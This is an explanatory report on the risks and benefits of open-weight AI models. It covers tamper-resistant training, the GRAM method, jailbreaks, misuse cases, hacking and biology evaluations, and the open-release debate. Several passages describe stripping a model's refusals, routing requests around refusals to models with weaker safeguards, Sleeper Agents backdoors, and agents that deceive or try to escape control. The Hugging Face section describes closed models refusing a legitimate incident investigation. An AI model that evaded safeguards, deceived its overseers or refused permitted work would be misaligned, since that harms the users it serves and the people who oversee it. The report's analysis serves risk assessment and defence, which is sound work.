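Developers would prefer a protection they could add to a model they already have. In one approach, they simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during further training and adjust the weights so that such fine-tuning is less effective. Another approach, called unlearning, trains the model to do badly on a chosen subject. The MaxEnt method, for example, makes the model's predictions about dangerous text as uncertain as possible.

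Neither approach has worked well. Casper said in November 2025 that the best methods of this kind usually withstood a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or "maybe a couple hundred at best". An attacker could complete that many steps on a small model in minutes or hours. Such training can also damage useful abilities that depend on the same weights.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same weakness in MaxEnt. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens reversed most of its effect, which suggests that MaxEnt had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

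### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering produces one model with fixed abilities, so a developer that wanted to give virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory but not to the public would have to train two. Roland and colleagues, mainly at the company AE Studio and in collaboration with Anthropic, tried to get both models from one training run, using a method they call GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules).

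GRAM adds a small block of weights, or module, for each dangerous subject to many layers of the network. The output of each of these layers is

core(*x*) + *m*₁ × module₁(*x*) + *m*₂ × module₂(*x*) + …

where *x* is the layer's input and each *m* is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Training sends each subject's knowledge to its own module.

1. When the model trains on general text, the core weights learn from it. Sometimes a randomly chosen module takes part too, so that the core works well with or without modules.
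2. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the result, but in the main experiment the core learned from it only half the time.
3. After training, the developer deletes the virology module to remove most of what the model learned about virology.

Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text and four specialised subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. One GRAM model performed about as well as five separately filtered models and took a fifth as much computation to train. It was nearly as good at general text as an ordinary model, and the modules made the affected layers at most 10 per cent larger in use.

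A model can still predict text on a topic to some extent after the module for that topic is removed. The researchers scored each model by the fraction of training an ordinary model needed to predict the same text equally well. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, GRAM scored 0.61 on one removed topic, which means it matched an ordinary model 61 per cent of the way through training. A model that had never trained on that topic scored 0.65. Both models still had general knowledge of language, which accounts for much of the skill of predicting any text.

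The performance gap between removed and retained subjects widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues caution that, in absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller models were. Scoring lower than an ordinary model on those subjects therefore does not guarantee that a very large model would be safe.

GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when the researchers hid the subject labels on half of the training data. The filtered models scored 0.85 on the removed subjects, while GRAM scored only 0.60. Once a module has specialised in virology, it seems to also absorb most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text. This could matter a great deal because real training data is often poorly labelled. However, the researchers removed labels at random, and a real filter is more likely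 to miss the same kinds of document repeatedly.

The evidence that GRAM resists tampering is much weaker than the evidence that filtering does. GRAM held up about as well as filtering in the same tests, but those tests used about half a million tokens, one six-hundredth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. The largest GRAM model was also about 150 times smaller than GLM-5.3. The researchers have not studied how GRAM interacts with the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and Anthropic has not used it in its products.

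A developer would have to delete the dangerous modules from a GRAM model before publishing it, because anyone with the file could switch disabled modules back on. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Dario Amodei nevertheless named this research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

### How missing knowledge can return

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when researchers included it in the prompt, as a search tool would. Filtering the training data keeps facts out of a model's memory but leaves its general ability to understand a document and apply it to a problem. A closed service can also screen the documents users upload and the searches the model runs, but someone with a downloaded copy can connect it to any collection of documents.

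How much this weakens the protection depends on where the dangerous knowledge is. If one public document contains it, filtering does little against a user who has that document. If it is scattered across hundreds of papers, or exists mainly as laboratory experience, the user first has to know what to look for, and a model without that background will be less help in finding it.

More capable models might work out the missing knowledge for themselves, a possibility raised in *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a question on the forum LessWrong. Nobody has tested this at the scale of the best current models. Casper and colleagues also leave open whether dangerous abilities could emerge from training data that contains only harmless documents.

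### Closed models fail too

A model's safeguards can be unreliable even when its weights are private. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could also remove its refusals as easily as those of a published model.

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can block a jailbreak for every user once it learns about the problem. In September 2026, the security company Mindgard got past the safeguards of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 and reported this to Moonshot. CBS News wrote that Mindgard had received no reply. Even an immediate fix would have protected only the copies whose owners installed it.

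Anthropic's biological cases show that monitoring can reveal where a blocked request came from, which a filter alone would not. Anthropic (2026) described the cases in a report on misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to study how to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* that the company then linked the work to a military research institute, although the application described the researchers as civilians. The company also found that the request had come through another AI platform, which got around Anthropic's regional restrictions.

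In another case, a researcher planning work on highly pathogenic bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters kept the researcher from using Anthropic's more capable models, but weaker models still helped with planning, analysis and writing. Monitoring can connect messages like these even if no single message looks alarming. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic identified about 35 separate research efforts of possible concern in 30 days of activity.

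These cases do not show that Anthropic prevented an attack. The users in the five published cases were working scientists, and Anthropic said it could not assert that they intended harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Such research can also lead to vaccines. Anthropic's report also cannot show how much misuse its monitoring missed.

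Account bans also worked only partly. After Anthropic closed the accounts in the chikungunya case, the operator regained access under new identities. When Claude refused a request, the intermediary platform had been sending it to other models with looser safeguards. One company's refusals therefore give limited protection when a comparable model with weaker safeguards is available, and an open-weight model without refusals would be a permanent fallback.

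### What better methods could mend

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the options to detect misuse, improve safeguards, control access and withdraw a model as "lost permanently" once the weights are public. Better training methods cannot restore these options, because they depend on who controls the computers running the model. Developers could still reduce how much dangerous ability the published file contains and make that ability harder to put back.

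Any such improvement has to last, because the protection in a published file stays the same while attackers get cheaper computing and better methods. Suppose a protection would cost $100,000 to overcome on the day of release. If that cost fell sixfold each year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, it would be under $3,000 two years later. A closed developer could strengthen its safeguards in that time.

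Developers can find out before release how well a model's safeguards hold by giving testers the weights and letting them fine-tune the model as an attacker would. Testing with prompts alone is not enough, because a user with the weights can also change the model. Casper and colleagues recommend fine-tuning tests, but Casper says that few developers have adopted them and that researchers do not yet agree on which are best.

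A developer could also release a model in stages, for example by publishing most of its layers and keeping the rest on the developer's own computers, so that nobody could run the whole model without the developer's service. The developer could then still monitor use and withdraw the model, provided that outsiders could not rebuild the missing layers. Casper says that keeping such an arrangement secure, efficient and competitive is still an open problem. Users would also lose some of what people want from open weights, such as independence from the developer and the ability to run the model offline.

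## How much open release adds to the risk of attack

A criminal gains nothing from removing a model's refusals if an older model, a search engine or a hired hacker would have done the job equally well. A developer judging a release therefore has to estimate its marginal risk, which is the harm the release adds. Many risk analyses now use this concept, which Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, credits to a 2024 framework by Kapoor and colleagues.

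### How to work out marginal risk

The calculation has four steps, shown here with invented figures.

1. Name the attacker and the attack. Four criminals who can program, but have never written an attack on a browser, want to break into small companies and have $50,000 to spend.
2. Measure what they could do without the new model. With ordinary hacking tools, older open-weight models and any closed models they can trick, they manage 40 break-ins a year.
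3. Measure what the model adds. With it, they manage 60.
4. Subtract what defenders can do. Companies use the same model to find and repair some of their own flaws, which prevents 12 of the 60 break-ins and leaves 48.

The release adds eight break-ins a year. A news report that criminals had used the model in 48 break-ins would be accurate, but that is six times the number that the release added. The last step includes only defences that result from the release, because other defences would also have reduced the original 40.

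Developers often leave the first step vague. Zhang proposes describing each attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The result can depend heavily on these details. A model that explains basic laboratory technique might greatly help a beginner but give a trained virologist no help, while one that saves an expert a month of work might be useless to the beginner.

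Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that the largest open-weight models mainly help well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Z.ai co-wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety. The argument is right about lone amateurs but less reassuring about organised crime. Running a compressed copy of GLM-5.3 on five rented cards would cost about $11,000 a month at the price assumed earlier, so the four criminals could afford it for more than four months. They could also avoid fine-tuning it themselves by downloading a copy that somebody else had altered.

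The second step is usually the hardest, because analysts who agree on every measurement can still disagree about which existing tools to count. The second *International AI Safety Report* makes this point and warns that small increases in risk can accumulate.

### How ten small increases add up

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attack succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts. Ten developers then publish models one after another, and each model raises the success rate by 15 per cent of its previous value.

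| Releases so far | Success rate | Added by the latest release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | | |
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| 2 | 2.6% | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 4.0% | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 8.1% | 1.1 points | 6.1 points |

Each developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, but together the models have quadrupled the success rate. The individual steps are also very hard to detect. At the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 37,000 attempts with each model to have a good chance of detecting the first step, but only about 200 with each to detect the difference between no releases and ten.

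Comparing every release with a fixed date, such as the start of the series, shows the total added risk but attributes the effects of the other nine releases to the tenth developer. If a rival would have published an equally capable model a month later, the tenth developer has added only a month of extra risk. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what that model changes, while a government writing a rule for all developers needs the total. The government would also have to subtract whatever attackers would have gained from closed models over the same period.

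### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI carefully attempted this calculation before it published its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) describe how they tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible, which they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them with access to the web. For hacking, they trained it to write and run code to solve "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

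The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the "High" risk level for both biology and hacking in the company's safety framework. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what was available. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only limited new harm, and OpenAI released it.

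The test was well designed for an open-weight release, because it did not rely on refusals that a user could remove. OpenAI probably also had better training methods and more computing power than most attackers. But OpenAI was judging its own product against its own threshold. The comparison with o3 also does not account for OpenAI's ability to filter and monitor o3's use, which kept attackers from freely using all of its capabilities.

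Zhang reports the scores from one of the biology tests, which covered practical know-how and troubleshooting. The larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The best models came within five points of the estimated score for human experts. The similar scores support OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss added little, but they also suggest that the models were nearing the test's ceiling, which would hide differences between them.

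The public models used as a baseline have since become much stronger. GLM-5.2, which CAISI rated about level with GPT-5.2, is already public, and a developer repeating the gpt-oss comparison now would also include GLM-5.3, which is even better at hacking. The developer could release a far more dangerous model than gpt-oss and still correctly report that the release added little risk.

OpenAI's other argument, that even its closed model was below the danger level, has become harder to make. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. CAISI later found GLM-5.2 about equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking, though this does not show that they are equal at biology. A developer can no longer assume that an open model is safe to release because it only matches earlier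 closed models.

### GLM-5.3 as a tool for attackers

The best evidence that open release adds a large risk comes from tests of GLM-5.3's ability to build attacks on software. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12 per cent), compared with 56 of 410 (about 14 per cent) for Claude Mythos Preview. Chance could easily account for the difference.

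On a second test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in four and Mythos Preview in six, according to Tom's Hardware. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero, as did GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. These counts are too small to rank the two leading models, and they only suggest that GLM-5.3 is better at this than the models that scored zero.

ExploitBench measures a narrow skill. CAISI explains that it covers 41 flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs web pages' code, and that the model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the fix, so it does not have to find the flaw itself. If Anthropic divided its 410 attempts evenly, it made ten at each flaw, and 50 successes could have come from as few as five flaws.

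The marginal risk of releasing GLM-5.3 depends on what attackers would otherwise have used, which for most was an older open-weight model or a closed model with safeguards. Comparing it with Mythos Preview shows how far open-weight models have come but doesn't measure marginal risk, because Anthropic never gave the public access to Mythos Preview. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the institute put the model's ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's. Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores rose by a similar factor. The release therefore added a good deal to the attack-code capability that anyone could download.

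The open release of GLM-5.2 added less to what the best-equipped attackers might get elsewhere. In CAISI's July tests, which gave credit for partial progress, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 per cent on ExploitBench, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. Both closed models were on public sale, but CAISI had turned off the filters on the public versions. How much of that ability an attacker could use depends on how often they could get past the filters without losing their account.

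GLM-5.3 also trails the leading American models. NIST, which includes CAISI, estimated the lag at about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In Irregular's simulations of attacks with several dependent stages, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. Pogorelec reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical.

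A low success rate gives little protection when attempts are cheap, because an attacker who can run a hundred and automatically check which ones worked may need only one to succeed. Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, and the model combined them into a working attack. This took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40 in fees.

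People still supplied some of the skill. In another of Anthropic's experiments, security researchers worked with GLM-5.3 to look for unknown software flaws. In one session the model found several in a browser and combined them so that a malicious web page could read files from a visitor's computer. The researchers knew which software was worth examining and could tell when the model had found a real flaw. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GLM-5.3 speeds up experts, but much weaker evidence that it lets beginners do expert work.

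Anthropic benefits commercially from these findings if they persuade customers that a free rival is dangerous. The general direction of its results is still credible, because two government bodies found GLM-5.3 unusually good at hacking for an open-weight model. Irregular is a less independent check because it has supplied Anthropic with test environments. The claim that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview is weaker, and depends mainly on one benchmark.

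### Misuse in the real world

Attackers have used both open-weight and closed models. In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, described malware aimed at Ukrainian government bodies that used an open-weight Qwen model while running. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state group. The attack is a confirmed misuse of an open-weight model, but it shows little added risk from open release, because the malware used the model to collect information and files, which other malware has long done without AI. The attackers also reached the model through a hosting service, which could have cut them off.

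Anthropic has described an espionage campaign in which the attackers used its closed model, and says it has since expanded its efforts to detect such attacks. The case shows that capable attackers can get help from AI without open weights, which raises the baseline risk against which the effect of open release should be measured. But Anthropic noticed the campaign and could respond, which no provider could have done if the attackers had run a downloaded model.

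This makes a count of known cases a poor way to compare open-weight and closed models. Companies that host closed models search their records for misuse and publish some of what they find. Investigators can trace an attack to a privately run model only if the attack leaves other evidence, such as a seized computer, leaked messages between the attackers, or malware that contains instructions to a model. Even then, they may not be able to tell which model helped write the code. Closed models would therefore make up most of the known cases even if attackers used open-weight ones more often.

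Some security specialists think private use will matter more than the abilities of the best models. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that private AI agents could help with many tasks. A criminal might supervise a team of agents through all the stages of an intrusion and only check on them occasionally. ExploitBench cannot measure this kind of help, because a model could save criminals a lot of labour without building a sophisticated attack. Saxe's argument is a forecast, not a report of attacks that have happened.

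### The evidence from biology

Written tests can measure a model's knowledge of biology, but making a weapon also takes practical work. Hong and colleagues tested more directly whether AI models help with such work, in a randomised trial of 153 novices doing laboratory tasks. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet.

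If the two groups were about the same size, those percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial can rule out only a very large effect. By a rough calculation, the results are consistent with AI having nearly doubled the success rate or greatly reduced it. The trial is good evidence that the models of the time did not make laboratory work easy for beginners, but only weak evidence that they gave no help.

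The models in the trial also date from mid-2025. Open-weight models have since overtaken the closed models of that period on general measures of ability, so the trial does not show what a beginner could do with a current open-weight model. Nor did it test trained biologists, while the users in Anthropic's published biology cases were working scientists. Scientists already have the manual skills that the novices lacked, and might benefit from the planning and troubleshooting that AI models do well.

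The newer evidence on open-weight models, such as SaferAI's finding of a short lag in biology, comes from tests on computers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. This result measures only how readily the model answers, because CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate. That readiness matters less on a downloaded model, because the user can remove the refusals.

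In 2025, models came close to expert scores on written troubleshooting, but beginners using AI still mostly failed in the laboratory. Either the written tests leave out what makes the work hard, or beginners could not make good use of advice that would have helped someone more experienced. A trial with newer models, more participants and some trained scientists could help show which explanation is right.

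### Why hacking and biology differ

| | Hacking | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Considerable for new attacks, but an agent can do much of the work itself | Manual laboratory skill, which a model can explain but not perform |
| Materials | A computer and an internet connection, perhaps with rented cards | A laboratory, equipment, chemicals and biological samples |
| Scale of harm | Usually stolen data, money or lost services; deaths are possible if hospitals or power fail | From a few victims to a pandemic, if the agent spreads between people |
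| Speed of repair | Days or weeks for browsers; years or never for some equipment | Often months or longer for new vaccines and treatments |

A hacking agent can carry out an attack from start to finish, so better software leads fairly directly to more attacks. It can also fail a hundred times in an afternoon while using few resources. In biology, a person has to act on the model's advice, and each attempt takes days or weeks and uses up supplies. Buying the materials may also attract attention that running a model at home would not. These obstacles give society ways to prevent a biological attack no matter who holds the weights.

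The obstacles help less once an attack has succeeded. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but no one can protect people from a new virus that quickly. Tse and colleagues assess the risk of releasing a model by its capabilities, the attackers' resources, and society's ability to withstand and recover from an attack. By that standard, a model that greatly improved hacking might be safer to publish than one that slightly raised the chance of a pandemic.

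Some invented figures show why small biological risks matter. If the yearly chance of an engineered outbreak that kills a million people is 1 in 1,000, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. A release that raised the chance to 1.2 in 1,000 would add 200 expected deaths a year while the higher chance lasted. No laboratory trial of a practical size could detect an increase that small.

### Catastrophe and ordinary crime

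Most of the evidence about GLM-5.3 concerns crime on a familiar scale, such as using an attack on an unpatched browser to steal files or extort a company. Many such attacks could cause very large losses, which is a good reason for concern, but they would not usually threaten a whole society. That would require attackers to disable essential services widely and keep them disabled while defenders tried to restore them. ExploitBench does not test this. Irregular's scenarios come somewhat closer because the model had to move through whole networks, but the networks were simulated and GLM-5.3 failed to complete 10 of the 13 scenarios.

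The biology results are more relevant to catastrophe, but they are also older or less direct. The trial used mid-2025 models, and OpenAI's worst-case test covered a model that others have since overtaken. A reassuring result can also be weaker evidence than a worrying one. Zhang quotes the researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

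The claim that open release adds substantially to the risk of attack is therefore well supported for hacking, where there are direct measurements, but unsettled for biology. Assessing the risk of an engineered pandemic takes more judgement, because the relevant trials with current open-weight models are missing and the harm could be far greater than from cybercrime.

There is even less evidence on whether open release makes loss of control more likely. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. According to The Straits Times, Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations documenting deception, concealed failures and attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models, but there was no evidence that any agent had independently escaped its operators' control. The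 most serious known escapes, in 2026, happened at companies that keep their best models closed. Those companies had records to search afterwards, while someone running a downloaded agent at home may keep no logs and has little reason to report an escape.

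## How open release could lower the risk

Defenders can download a published model as easily as attackers can. Supporters of open release think this access protects people better than secrecy. Many also fear what a few companies or governments might do with AI that nobody else can inspect or run.

### The July letter and Amodei's reply

A group of companies put this case to American policymakers in an open letter dated 24 July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Much of it is about the economy. With open weights, a business can adapt an advanced model without paying frontier prices or depending on one supplier. The signatories conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that altered copies are hard to trace. They still opposed a ban, partly on grounds of safety:

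- When attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks.
- Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, whereas many people can examine a published model and develop safeguards for it.
- Relying on a few closed models creates a few single points of failure.

In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by early August. Many of them profit from free models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Amazon rents out the computers, and dozens of the smaller companies build products on them. Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with free ones, did not sign.

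Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He agreed that open weights widen access to AI, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse, because the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate American businesses. His greatest worry was that an authoritarian government would build models more powerful than American ones and use them for conquest or repression, which it could do without ever publishing them.

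Amodei rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite "at least as likely" and wanted tests before release to settle the matter. The signatories had made weaker claims, writing that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety and that defenders need comparable models. Defenders could need them even if attackers gain more from open release. But policymakers deciding whether to allow the release of a dangerous model need to know who gains more, and neither the letter nor the reply includes data on that.

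### OpenAI's position

OpenAI signed the letter after it first appeared, according to Willison. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *The Defender's Window*, a warning about open-weight models with strong hacking skills. He wrote that the latest of them, due at the end of August, "seems likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name the model, but The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* reports that his post linked to GLM-5.3.

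The warning is consistent with the letter, whose signatories admitted the risks and opposed only a prohibition. OpenAI's practice fits the letter less well. Brockman wrote that the company had begun to release its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, to give them an advantage over attackers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of access for approved defenders and a model specialised in security. OpenAI therefore seems to prefer giving defenders a head start with its most capable hacking models to giving everyone equal access.

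OpenAI wrote in its cybersecurity action plan that AI with advanced hacking skills will almost certainly become available worldwide, and that the question is whether democratic societies can first use their lead to build lasting defences. On that view, OpenAI and supporters of immediate release disagree largely about timing.

### Finding, repairing and installing

A defender has to find a flaw, repair it and install the repair on every affected machine. AI speeds up these steps by very different amounts.

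In this invented example, an attacker and a defender get the same model on the same day and both find the same flaw two days later. The attacker needs eight more days to build an attack and choose targets, so the attack is ready on day 10. The table shows how many days each system stays exposed after that. It also shows the exposure if defenders get the model 30 days before attackers, and if only attackers have it and defenders take 40 days to find the flaw with older tools.

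| System | Time to repair and install | Days exposed with equal access | Days exposed with a 30-day head start | Days exposed if only attackers have the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own website | 2 days | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| A web browser | 11 days | 3 | 0 | 41 |
| Hospital equipment | 360 days | 352 | 322 | 390 |

Equal access is enough to protect the website, because its owner can install a repair at once. Brockman reports that he asked a publicly available OpenAI model to check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour, though he thought many were probably not exploitable on their own. A head start would end the browser's exposure. It would cut the hospital's exposure by 30 days, but the hospital would still be exposed for most of a year, so it would gain far more from faster installation than from any decision about who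 gets the model.

The last column is the best argument for open release. If attackers will get a comparable model anyway, withholding it from defenders makes every system less safe. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) therefore compares how long sophisticated attackers need to obtain an adequate substitute by any route with how long defenders need to obtain one they can legally use. It finds that the available evidence doesn't establish either delay. The open-weight lag can't be used to estimate them, because it measures the time between release dates. A foreign intelligence service might get a substitute sooner than the lag suggests, and a hospital might take much longer to get one through its purchasing department.

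The evidence on repair is discouraging. By 22 May, about six weeks after the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of repairs for only 97 of them, or 6 per cent, according to Anthropic's count as reproduced by the security mailing list Openwall (2026). In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that progress used to depend on finding flaws and now depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that so few had been repaired and objected that Anthropic had not released enough detail for anyone to check. Some of the reports must have been recent, so the eventual share will be higher.

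AI does much better where no maintainer or user has to act. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), one system in a contest held by the American military research agency DARPA found 77 per cent of the flaws that organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and patched 61 per cent. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes live contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computers for 15 minutes. When a defence counted only if it kept the service running, the success rates of defence and attack showed no statistically significant difference, though this does not prove that they were equal. Because the defending agents could change their machines immediately, the result is good evidence about the website in the table but weak evidence about the hospital.

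### When better models favour the defender

When attackers and defenders improve equally, the improvement can favour attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the attacker and defender independently find the same share of them, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds before the attacker can exploit it.

| Share each side finds | Flaws the attacker finds | Of those, flaws the defender missed |
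|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 |

The attacker does best when both sides find half the flaws. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe reached a similar conclusion in 2019, when they analysed what happens as attackers and defenders both invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that this is relevant only if companies invest in defence. Repairs matter just as much. If both sides find 90 flaws but the defender repairs only 6 per cent of those it finds, as in Anthropic's early count, the attacker is left with about 85 usable flaws, compared with 9 if the defender repaired them all.

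Programmers also keep adding flaws, so the total does not stay at 100. Brockman expects AI to help with this too, and says that OpenAI is training models to write far more secure code than people do. Bengio and colleagues say that defenders of hospitals, power grids and other critical services are slow to adopt AI tools because they need reliability and there is no standard way to assure the tools' quality, while attackers can use whatever works.

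### Why the argument is weaker for biology

In software, a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it before anyone attacks, but nobody can do the same for the human immune system. A vaccine against a new virus must be designed, tested in trials, manufactured and delivered, and an AI model helps mainly with the design. Amodei gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped COVID-19 vaccines into use, and says defence would take several years "in the best case".

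His claim about the attacker is more speculative. He worries that sufficiently capable models might let people quickly turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials, but the laboratory trial with novices did not find that the models of 2025 made such work easy. If attackers still need years of practical work, defenders have more time than he fears. The defences that are most useful to set up in advance, such as better ventilation or checks on orders of synthetic DNA, also work the same way whether a model's weights are public or private.

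The number of people who hold a dangerous capability matters more when defence is slow. Bostrom imagined in 2017 that engineering a destructive microorganism might become cheap while protection stayed prohibitively expensive. With many independent actors, he expected somebody to release it eventually, perhaps by accident or as part of a blackmail attempt. If, for illustration, each holder had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a year, the yearly chance of a release would be 0.1 per cent with ten holders and 63 per cent with 10,000. Thousands of well-meaning holders might make up for the one who releases it if they could send everybody a repair overnight, but they cannot when defence is slow.

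### The open model that Hugging Face needed

The clearest real example of the defence argument comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The company had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruding agents and wanted AI to help reconstruct what they had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company first tried leading closed models. Their safeguards blocked the requests because these contained real attack commands and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused.

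Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished an analysis in hours that would usually take days. No stolen credentials or attack data left its systems during the analysis. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

An approved-access programme could have solved the refusals, and Brockman now tells companies to apply for OpenAI's before they have an emergency. But the data would still have left Hugging Face, and the company would have depended on a supplier. In this case the attacking agents were OpenAI's own, which Hugging Face did not know when it chose its tools.

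The case supports making a capable open-weight model available, but not necessarily releasing the most capable one. GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier and was still good enough for the task. Without it, Hugging Face might have managed with an older open-weight model or slower human analysis. The company has an interest in the debate because it hosts open-weight models and signed the July letter, but it wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

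### What outsiders can learn from weights

Some safety research requires a model's weights because researchers have to alter the model or watch its internal activity. Anthropic, for instance, could measure the cost of removing GLM-5.3's refusals only because Z.ai had published the weights. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model requests, failed.

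This experiment shows that access to weights is useful, but not that publishing them is, because the teams studied a private model. The successful teams also had the training data. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* notes that developers of open-weight models usually keep that data secret. Much outside testing requires neither weights nor training data. For example, Pogorelec reports that Irregular saw GLM-5.3 violate its instructions in one evaluation, which testers could also have observed through a paid service.

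Researchers cannot yet work out everything a large model will do by examining its weights. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. This behaviour survived standard safety training. Someone who downloaded such a model without knowing about the trigger might use it for a long time without noticing the problem. Tools for studying a model's internal activity can detect some planted behaviour, but nobody can use them to prove that a large model has none.

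Weights also don't explain how a behaviour arose, and for that METR wanted investigators to have training data and interviews with staff as well.

Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, told a conference in November that everyone can see the vulnerabilities in an open model, so people can fix them. The letter's signatories also compare open models with open-source software. The comparison is only partly right, because faults in a neural network are harder to correct. A programmer who finds a mistake in open-source code can point to the faulty line and propose a correction, but a fault in a neural network is usually spread across many weights. Correcting it takes more training, which may not fully work and may have side effects.

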